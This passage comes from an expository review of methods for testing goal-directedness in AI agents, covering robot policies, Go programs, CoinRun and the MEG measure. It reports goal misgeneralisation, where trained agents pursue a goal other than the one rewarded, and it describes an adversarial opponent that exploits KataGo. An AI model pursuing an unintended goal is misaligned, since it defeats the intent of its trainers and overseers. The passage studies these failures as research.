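These models do depend on their cameras, however. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, the models almost never succeeded. This resembles the last step of Powers's test, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a black image is itself unfamiliar. A network might respond to it with useless movements even if it normally used the camera only to recognise its task. Fei and colleagues think the models rely on fixed links between visual input and actions, which would make them something like the grid's lookup table with many of its entries missing.

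Newer models cope much better with changed arm positions. *PRTS* (2026) describes a model that also learns to estimate how likely an action is to lead to the outcome described in the instruction. This extra training raised its success rate with changed arm positions from 56.1 to 72.4 per cent, without any change in the robot data. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduced a model that learns which parts of the future scene depend on the robot's actions.

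| Model | Results from | Standard LIBERO | Changed arm position |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues, October 2025 | 94.2% | 6.0% |
| PRTS | *PRTS*, April 2026 | 98.4% | 72.4% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed*, October 2026 | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM*, October 2026 | 98.2% | 96.2% |

ΔWAM has almost closed the gap for arm positions, but it succeeded only 58.4 per cent of the time when the object layout changed. In a LIBERO-PRO test that swaps the positions of two objects, PRTS succeeded only 24.3 per cent of the time, though this was the best result in its comparison.

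These figures are less reliable than their decimals make them look. For changed arm positions, π0.5 scores 58.0 per cent in *PRTS* and 77.5 in *ΔWAM*, and a rerun of π0 in *ΔWAM* got 40.8 per cent instead of 6.0. *ΔWAM* also reports an overall success rate of 87.8 per cent, but its rates for the seven kinds of change, weighted by the number of LIBERO-Plus tests of each kind, average only about 83 per cent. That would put ΔWAM behind π0.5, which has 85.7.

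Tests that disturb a robot once it is moving are less common. *CARE* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for robot arms begin from fixed states and give little opportunity to test recovery from a failure partway through a task. *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes current policies as fragile when something changes during a task, and adds a separate program that detects when the robot has gone off course. The program works out how the policy would have continued from a recent good state, then moves the robot and the objects so that the policy can take over again. Success rates rose by up to 85 percentage points without retraining. The policy is persistent only when combined with the program, so a tester has to specify whether the program counts as part of the system.

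A success rate can also hide the best evidence of goal-directedness. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes a run with a changed camera angle in which a robot dropped a bowl, picked it up again and completed the task. The second attempt is the most informative part of the run for a test of goal-directedness, because it shows the robot recovering from a slip. The paper treats the drop and retry as a fault that the success rate conceals, which is reasonable if the aim is smooth performance.

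### Practising for the test

An agent may pass because it has trained on the same perturbations that the tester uses. Fei and colleagues, for example, tried to make a version of OpenVLA more robust with a new training set of over 20,000 successful runs. The set included six of their seven kinds of change, all but the arm's starting position.

| Change | In the new training data? | Success before | Success after |
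|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Arm position | No | 21.7% | 30.3% |

The camera angles in the new training data differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. The policy would have looked very robust in a test that changed only the camera, but it failed more than two-thirds of the time when the arm's position changed. The 8.6-point gain for arm positions is therefore the better guide to how much the training improved general robustness.

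The same thing happens in the cooking game Overcooked, in which agents make and serve onion soup. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, made up to three small changes before each game, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. In one kitchen, agents that had always trained from the usual start averaged 341.8 points without changes and 88.4 with random ones. Agents that had trained from a variety of changed starts averaged 311.7 and 240.2. Most of the random starts in the test must have been new to these agents, since their training included only a few, but they were of a familiar kind.

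Practised robustness is still real, because an agent that reaches its end from a thousand starts has a wide basin of attraction whether or not it practised from them. The ancestors of today's flatworms had plenty of practice at regenerating, and nobody discounts flatworm regeneration for that reason. The problem is predicting what the agent will do after a new kind of disturbance. If it passed by storing a response to each familiar situation, it may fail at the first unfamiliar one, as the Brute does.

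The obvious precaution is to keep some kinds of perturbation out of training. *StarVLA-α* (2026) does this by training only on standard LIBERO and then testing on LIBERO-Plus. The results therefore show whether the policy's learning carries over to changed conditions, not how well it fits training data designed to make it robust. It is harder to ensure that the test perturbations are new to a model pretrained on a huge collection of other robot data, which may already contain similar changes. Witty and colleagues' unreachable states avoid this problem, but only when the tester knows exactly where the agent trained.

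### Failing for lack of skill

A failed test can also mislead. A robot that drops a cup and stops may have no goal, or it may never have learned to pick up a cup lying on its side. *Recova* (2026) points out that most training data for vision-language-action models show successful runs from standard starts and little about how to recover from failure. Wang and Liu likewise think their changes mostly made agents incompetent, rather than leading them to pursue another goal as a well-known agent did in the game CoinRun.

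Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result on the task, R_random is the average result of choosing actions at random, and R_able is the average result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. GD is 1 when the model does as well as it can, even if that is not very well, and 0 when it does no better than chance.

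The tests take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks that the model moves by typing commands. In one task, it has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model can measure them, but each measurement is off by a random amount, typically around 10 per cent. It can measure a block any number of times and average the results.

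To find R_able, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate block heights and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers by a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair averages 17. If a model's R_able is 16.8 centimetres but its towers average only 15.9, its GD is (15.9 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.5.

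Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any.

In another task, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, but each of its actions had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. The program also sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage into its reports to the model. No model did this task perfectly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had a GD close to 1, because they built about as well here as they did when building was their only job. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build a given arrangement, but it did no better than the others on the full task, so its GD was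 lower, a difference that the success rate alone would not show.

In a simpler test of persistence, the models had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height. A model could then start again or give up. Among the non-Gemini models, those with higher goal-directedness (GD) on the other tasks tended to rebuild more.

These tests date from March and April 2025, and the models are far behind current ones, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. One weakness, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method assumes a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If a model is equally careless on both, R_able will be too low and the model will look fully goal-directed. The researchers also excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This was rare for the larger models, but an unfinished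 run could be the kind of failure that a test of persistence should count. Repetition can also mislead, since some weaker models took many measurements only because they were stuck in a loop.

A tester could make the same comparison with a robot. If it can move its arm from an odd position to the usual one when that is the whole task, but fails to do so when it needs to pick up a tin of soup, lack of skill is a poor explanation. The results in *Imagining Recovery* suggest that policies often do lack the skill. They frequently finished the task after the added program had put them back in a familiar state, so the skill they lacked was getting back to that state.

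### Traps for Go programs

KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human, provides a striking example of this kind of failure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained to look for KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo without playing Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. People can learn this trick and use it without a computer.

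The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap.

KataGo still seems to be directed at winning, since it wins from a very wide range of positions against very strong opponents. In these defeats, it seems to misjudge whether a ring of stones is safe, and it would presumably make the same mistake if tested on such rings separately. Everitt and colleagues' measure would then count the defeats against its skill, not its goal-directedness.

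A random sample of starts can also miss holes in a basin of attraction. Positions from ordinary games would almost never have exposed the hole in KataGo's, and finding it took an opponent trained to look for weaknesses. Wang and Liu saw a milder version in Overcooked. In the kitchen where random changes cut the score from 341.8 to 88.4, changes they chose to confuse the agent cut it to 36.8.

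## Which goal a convergent policy has

Many small animals in lakes sink at dawn and rise at dusk. Suppose a biologist released some of them at ten different depths on a sunny morning and they all gathered in the same layer. They might have been heading for a certain depth, a certain level of light, or somewhere fish could not see them. That layer offers all three, so releasing more animals at more depths would never show which of these was their goal.

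Wright's artificial lights avoid this problem, because a lamp changes the light without changing the depth or the fish. Clouds have a similar effect. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche* reports that plankton respond quickly when cloud cover changes the light, and that they commonly stay below the depth where the light reaches a certain threshold, so their movement tracks light.

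The benefit of the movement is a separate question. Okasha favours escape from predators over Wright's explanation, oxygen supply, and *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* also mentions protection from ultraviolet radiation. *5α-cyprinol sulfate, a bile salt from fish, induces diel vertical migration* reports that this chemical sets off the movement in the water flea *Daphnia*, so a lamp test might give a different result in water that had never held fish.

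Okasha thinks a behaviour's goal clearly differs from its function only when the benefit merely accompanies the goal. If reaching the goal causes the benefit, the goal is itself useful, and a biologist could also call it the function. By that standard, the plankton are a less clear example than he suggests, because dim light is part of what makes the water safe.

### The coin at the end of the level

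Training can leave the same ambiguity in an artificial agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Every training level had a new layout, but the agent always started at the left and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably.

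The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. Testing the agent only on more levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the problem.

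An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent blind to the coin got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Those figures also show why a baseline matters when defining goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires the agent to earn a low reward in the new situation, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define "low". A success rate of 59 per cent looks low only when compared with the 55 per cent that an agent achieves without trying.

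Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze, where a simulated mouse had to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

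### Moving the target, and what that misses

A target perturbation can separate goals that coincided in training. The tester puts the candidate targets in different places and sees which one the policy follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line to see whether it followed colour or shape. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, leaving out cases where the red line was in the way.

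Like Powers's test, this one can distinguish only between goals that the tester has thought of. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not seeking the coin, but it could have been seeking either the right-hand side or the wall at the end. To find out, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached this wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. This shows that the agent was not seeking the coin's original location, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as navigating there, which is where it ended up when the wall was solid.

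"Move right" also has alternatives. The agent always started at the left, so it may have been moving away from its starting point. Telling these goals apart would require a level that starts at the right. Scheffler's example of a cat that might be waiting for a mouse or a bird presents the same difficulty.

The agent's training involved a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward each situation will lead to. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. A tester who inferred the policy's goal from these estimates would have wrongly chosen the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin from the same rewards in the same levels.

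An agent that ignores a moved target may also have no goal that carries over to the new setting. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned to cross a small grid to a goal in the top right corner while avoiding lava. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. An agent that gets stuck has lost its skill, so the result is weak evidence of what it was pursuing, although the paper presents it as goal misgeneralisation. After moving a target, a tester should check whether the policy still reliably reaches anything.

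Adding an object to the environment can reveal an attraction that the success rate doesn't show. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate to a goal square on a grid drawn in text. In one version they added a key that was useless because there was no door. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

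The model's instructions explained keys and doors, so it may have collected the key to use on a later door, although none appeared. It may instead have had a second goal of collecting keys. Replacing the key with an object that no door needs would help to distinguish these explanations.

None of these tests modifies the agent, but an experimenter can also try to change the goal inside it. The octanol treatment seems to have done this in two-headed flatworms, and researchers have done it in a maze-solving network by editing its internal activity.

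### Training that separates the goals

If an ambiguous training set causes goal misgeneralisation, a less ambiguous one should reduce it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. The maze was harder to fix, because the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared in quite a large region around the corner during training.

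Two per cent is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if a policy could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner can then lose at most 0.01 from its average score by ignoring the cheese. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well produce this mouse.

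Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved the general version. Let α be the share of levels that distinguish the two goals, and ε the shortfall in performance that training tolerates. Whenever α ≤ ε, some policy that fully pursues the wrong goal performs well enough to pass. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it also happened in their experiments. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. In a version where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough to stop the mouse from pursuing the dish.

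The proposed remedy is to train the agent more often on levels where its regret is high. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the policy's own score. A second program searches for high-regret levels during training. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels become more common until ignoring the cheese is no longer a good strategy. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best possible average on any mix of the available levels.

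In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested worked when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The most powerful method could edit levels and knew the best possible score on each. It worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, the smallest nonzero share tested.

Without that knowledge, the program has to estimate the best possible score from the best result so far. In the maze with keys and chests, these estimates were so misleading that the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a reward signal that is correct in the rare levels and a way to find or create those levels.

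Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran an unusually thorough target perturbation. They put the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed, and mapped which positions the mouse could handle. Mice trained with the better methods handled more of them. A test with only one or two new positions could easily have missed the ones where the mouse failed.

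### Predicting a goal from training

It would help to know in advance which of the possible goals an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some learned a single target, such as a red cross, and others learned one target and then another. The researchers then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects (276 pairs), running 100 episodes per pair to see which object it reached first.

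They described each agent's choices by giving every object a score, s. The probability that the agent chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

so equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, where guessing would get about half. The agents had never had to choose between such objects for a reward, so they could have behaved erratically. Instead, each had something close to a consistent ranking, which describes its goal better than any single object does.

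Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the gem of the right colour to the line of the right shape, so a tester can't assume that agents generally favour one or the other. Agents also still valued features they had learned to value in the first stage of training after the second stage, even if the second target had none of them. A tester who knew only about the last stage would miss part of the agent's goal.

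Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model may not yet capture how earlier goals influence later ones. Brown and Young used one type of network in one type of maze, and trained each agent only once.

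### Two goals in two corridors

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to identify which goal an agent has by inferring its reward function from its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead ask how far a system has a goal. The basic difficulty in identifying the goal is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

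A small example shows how a second environment can help. A corridor has seven cells in a row, with object Y in cell 1 and object X in cell 7. A run ends when the agent reaches either object. The agent may start in any cell between them, and each step of delay makes a reward worth 10 per cent less to it. Consider two possible agents:

- The first values X at 1 and Y at nothing.
- The second values X at 1 and Y at 0.5.

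The first agent always goes to X. For the second agent, Y compares best with X when it starts in cell 2, one step from Y and five from X. Even there, going to Y is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and going to X is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so it goes to X from every start. Changing the starting cell in this corridor therefore cannot distinguish the two agents.

Now the tester lengthens the corridor and moves X to cell 12.

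| Start | Value of going to Y | Value of going to X | Second agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Y |
| Cell 3 | 0.41 | 0.39 | Y |
| Cell 4 | 0.36 | 0.43 | X |
| Cell 5 | 0.33 | 0.48 | X |

The first agent still goes to X from every starting cell, so the agents now behave differently, but only when they start in cell 2 or 3. A tester who moved X but started every run from the middle would have seen no difference.

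The point where the second agent switches also shows roughly what value, v, it places on Y. Because the agent chooses Y from cell 3, 0.9²v must be at least 0.9⁹, so v is at least 0.48. Because it chooses X from cell 4, 0.9³v can be at most 0.9⁸, so v is at most 0.59. This calculation depends on knowing how much the agent discounts delayed rewards. If it discounted them by 20 per cent per step instead of 10, the same choices would put v between 0.21 and 0.33.

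The two corridors do not rule out every alternative. An agent that heads for the right-hand end behaves exactly like the first agent, because X is at the right-hand end both times. Swapping the two objects would distinguish the two agents.

### How far choosing environments can go

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) analyses how much a tester can learn about an agent's reward function by observing its behaviour in several environments. In each environment, the observed behaviour is optimal under a set of reward functions. The tester can rule out any reward function that is not in all of these sets.

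Two ambiguities about an agent's rewards always remain. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent should do. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't either in Amin and Singh's setting, where the agent keeps collecting reward indefinitely. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh reasonably treat this as a difference in units.

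The other possibility is that every state is worth the same to the agent. Anything such an agent does is optimal, including going to X every time. This possibility matters more for a test of goal-directedness, because optimality alone can never rule out an agent with no preferences. A tester also has to assume that an indifferent agent would be very unlikely to end up in the same place so often.

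Apart from these ambiguities, a tester who can build any environment can identify the rewards as precisely as required:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose within each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until one is left, which is the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. These odds give the state's value.

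The tester can run many of these choices in a single environment, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and values accurate to about a thousandth of the range, each of the three steps takes about ten environments.

Real testers have less freedom, and Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only put up walls in a grid of 100 cells. One cell was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged some cell's value by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. Choosing 25 mazes at random left an error of at least 0.97. A few well-chosen perturbations can therefore reveal more about an agent's goal than many arbitrary ones.

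### When the agent is wrong about the world

These results assume that the agent acts in the best way for its goal in every new maze, which requires it to understand each one. Arghal and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents built on language models. It may not hold in CoinRun either, where an agent that runs past a moved coin might be indifferent to coins or might fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place.

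Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how much this uncertainty matters. They suppose that an agent acts on an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. The model may still be wrong about situations that never came up there.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its known goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels. In training, 40 per cent of patients were at level 1. B cured all of these patients and A cured half of them. The AI now has to treat people who all take a second drug that puts them at level 1.

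An observer cannot rule out the AI choosing either A or B. The other 60 per cent of patients may differ in hidden ways, and nobody has seen how they respond at level 1. The AI could expect B to cure anywhere from none to all of them, and the same goes for A. It could therefore expect an overall cure rate of 40 to 100 per cent for B and 20 to 80 per cent for A, so B's expected advantage could be anything between −40 and +80 percentage points.

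Bellot and colleagues show that watching the agent in more environments can narrow this range. They also give an exact condition for when an observer can exclude a decision after a known change of this kind. But if the agent knows only that something has changed and not how, the observer can't exclude any decision based on its past behaviour.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the range again. If the AI has learned to pursue its own idea of health, and that idea classifies at least 90 per cent of the patients who are actually healthy as healthy, the range for B's advantage is −64 to +82 points. If nothing connects the AI's idea of health to the real one, the range is −100 to +100, and the observer has learned nothing about what the AI will do.

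Moving a target therefore tests an agent's goal and its beliefs together. The comparison with an agent that cannot see the coin suggests that the coin's position hardly affects what the CoinRun agent does, but it cannot show whether the CoinRun agent fails to detect the coin or detects it and keeps running.

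## Measures that ask how well a goal predicts behaviour

Nobody knows whether the CoinRun agent sees the moved coin, but we can predict most of its moves by assuming that it wants to go right. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would consider that a good reason to say it has a goal. He argued that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the intentional stance. Several researchers have turned this idea into formulas that measure how well a goal predicts a system's choices. These formulas are the main alternative to the convergence test, which measures how reliably a system reaches the goal.

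### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising this function predicts its decisions. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

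1. Choose the decision (left or right) and the utility function (1 for getting the cheese, −1 for missing it).
2. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies describe a range of model mice, from one that always gets the cheese to one that never does.
3. Find the model mouse that best predicts the real one. The score for each prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did.
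4. Subtract the score of a guess that treats every action as equally likely.

As a formula,

MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π is the real policy, π′ is a model policy, s is what the system observes, d is what it does and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E_π is the average over the real policy's behaviour, and "max" means taking the best model policy.

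The best model mouse here also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a 50–50 guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would have the same MEG, because the goal "avoid the cheese" would predict its behaviour perfectly. Tasks with more decisions allow higher scores, which makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

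Multiplying every utility by the same number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the MEG. However, a commenter on the forum post *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* pointed out that adding a constant to all the values changes the result of that post's formula, even though the goal stays the same.

MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If the goal is rain, for example, every policy has the same average utility because nothing the mouse does changes the weather. The most random policy with that utility chooses every action with equal probability, so it predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than the guess in step 4. In a rainy week, someone who only counted outcomes would find that the mouse "reached" a wet day from every starting point.

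### The cliff experiments

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG on a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points in a goal square at the top right. It loses 10 points on the cliff squares between the start and the goal, and 1 point on any other square. On three moves in ten, wind also pushes it up one square.

In one experiment, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" took an optimal policy and made it deviate at random more and more often. The paper measured the policy's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the true reward, and then for the best-fitting reward that a neural network could find.

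| Rate of random actions | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Most of the drop in score occurs at low rates of random action. A policy with no random actions scored 37.8 for the true reward, and a rate of 10 per cent removed over nine-tenths of that. This is probably because the model policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Random actions are just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, so a model policy that is good at reaching the goal predicts them badly.

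In another experiment, the goal region grew from one square to two, three and four, and the best policies for these regions had MEG scores of 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decrease, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it, but the last score is slightly higher than the one before. The MEG for the best reward found with a neural network stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the true one did. With a single goal square, the network's reward scored 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8, so the search had not found the best reward. In general, the search gives only a lower limit on the highest possible MEG.

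### Agents, devices and random rewards

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, which is easy to beat. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used a tougher competitor. They compared the hypothesis that a system is an agent pursuing a goal with the hypothesis that it is a device, which follows a direct rule from what it senses to what it does. Starting from even odds,

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

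where M_g is the average probability of the behaviour over many possible goals, and M_d is its average probability over many possible rules.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of it. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead, is also purely reactive, but Orseau and colleagues would treat it as an agent because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a full list of its weights.

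They tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. When the triangle circled for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another counted as an agent only if the calculation allowed agents to change their goals, so the result depends on which kinds of agent are considered.

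Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward than from choosing every action at random. Their measure is the ratio of these two probabilities:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions)

In a row of three cells, an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, which allows 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 policies. If each cell gets a random reward and the agent is very patient, the best policy is to go to the most rewarding cell and stay there. Each of the three policies of this kind has a probability of 1/3 under random rewards and 1/12 under random actions, so G is 4. The other nine policies, such as one that goes back and forth forever, have a G of 0.

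Larger problems have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy came from a random reward. G is then p/(1 − p). In small artificial environments, the most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state.

Their results in a taxi-driving game were inconclusive. In about half of the states where a trained policy stayed put, they changed its action to a movement. The classifier rated these altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, so it may have learned to detect constant movement rather than the pursuit of a goal.

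They also fine-tuned a language model on maths problems, sometimes giving it feedback on every word fragment and sometimes on only one or ten. A classifier could tell these versions apart even on a new set of problems. But there is little reason to think a model given less feedback has more of a goal, so this result is weak evidence about goal-directedness.

In a newer approach, the observer is a trained agent. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, trained an agent to collect food on a grid. They then used its networks as the starting point for a program that watched another agent head for the lower left edge while a decoy moved at random. The program learned to perform almost as well as the real agent by imitating it, so the decoy must have been less useful to copy. The method does not produce a goal-directedness score. A decoy that slid steadily towards one edge, like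 a marble on a slope, would be a harder test.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues worry that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

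For example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse should choose to go right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, it should choose to go left.

In this further kind of perturbation, the tester changes the effects of the system's actions and leaves its state and goal alone. Ashby's ultrastable autopilot, which can cope with reversed connections, would pass. But the system needs an opportunity to learn about the change. A mouse can adapt to the new ice over many trials, but not if it meets the ice without warning in a single trial.

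The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the tester changes the rules so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

A finished thermostat fails this test. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Most trained policies also fail, because they stop changing when training ends. Kenton and colleagues reply that the designers would have built a different thermostat, and that training would have produced a different policy. They therefore treat a system and the process that created it as a single agent. This reasonably explains where the goal-directedness comes from, but it doesn't much help someone who has only the finished policy. A policy with a memory might still pass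 if it detected during an episode that its moves were having the opposite of their usual effect.

The result also depends on which variables the tester includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that whether the test finds an agent in a given situation can depend on whether the modeller represents the ice's slipperiness as a separate variable.

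### The marble, the script and the lookup table

Suppose a policy on the five-by-five grid starts in the bottom left corner and has eight moves to reach the top right. It has to go right four times and up four times, in any order, so 70 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences succeed. The model policy that always succeeds but is otherwise random chooses each of those 70 with equal probability. Any policy that always takes the same successful route therefore has a MEG of ln(65,536/70) ≈ 6.8. The blind script, the lookup table and the goal reader all go right and then up, so they score 6.8.

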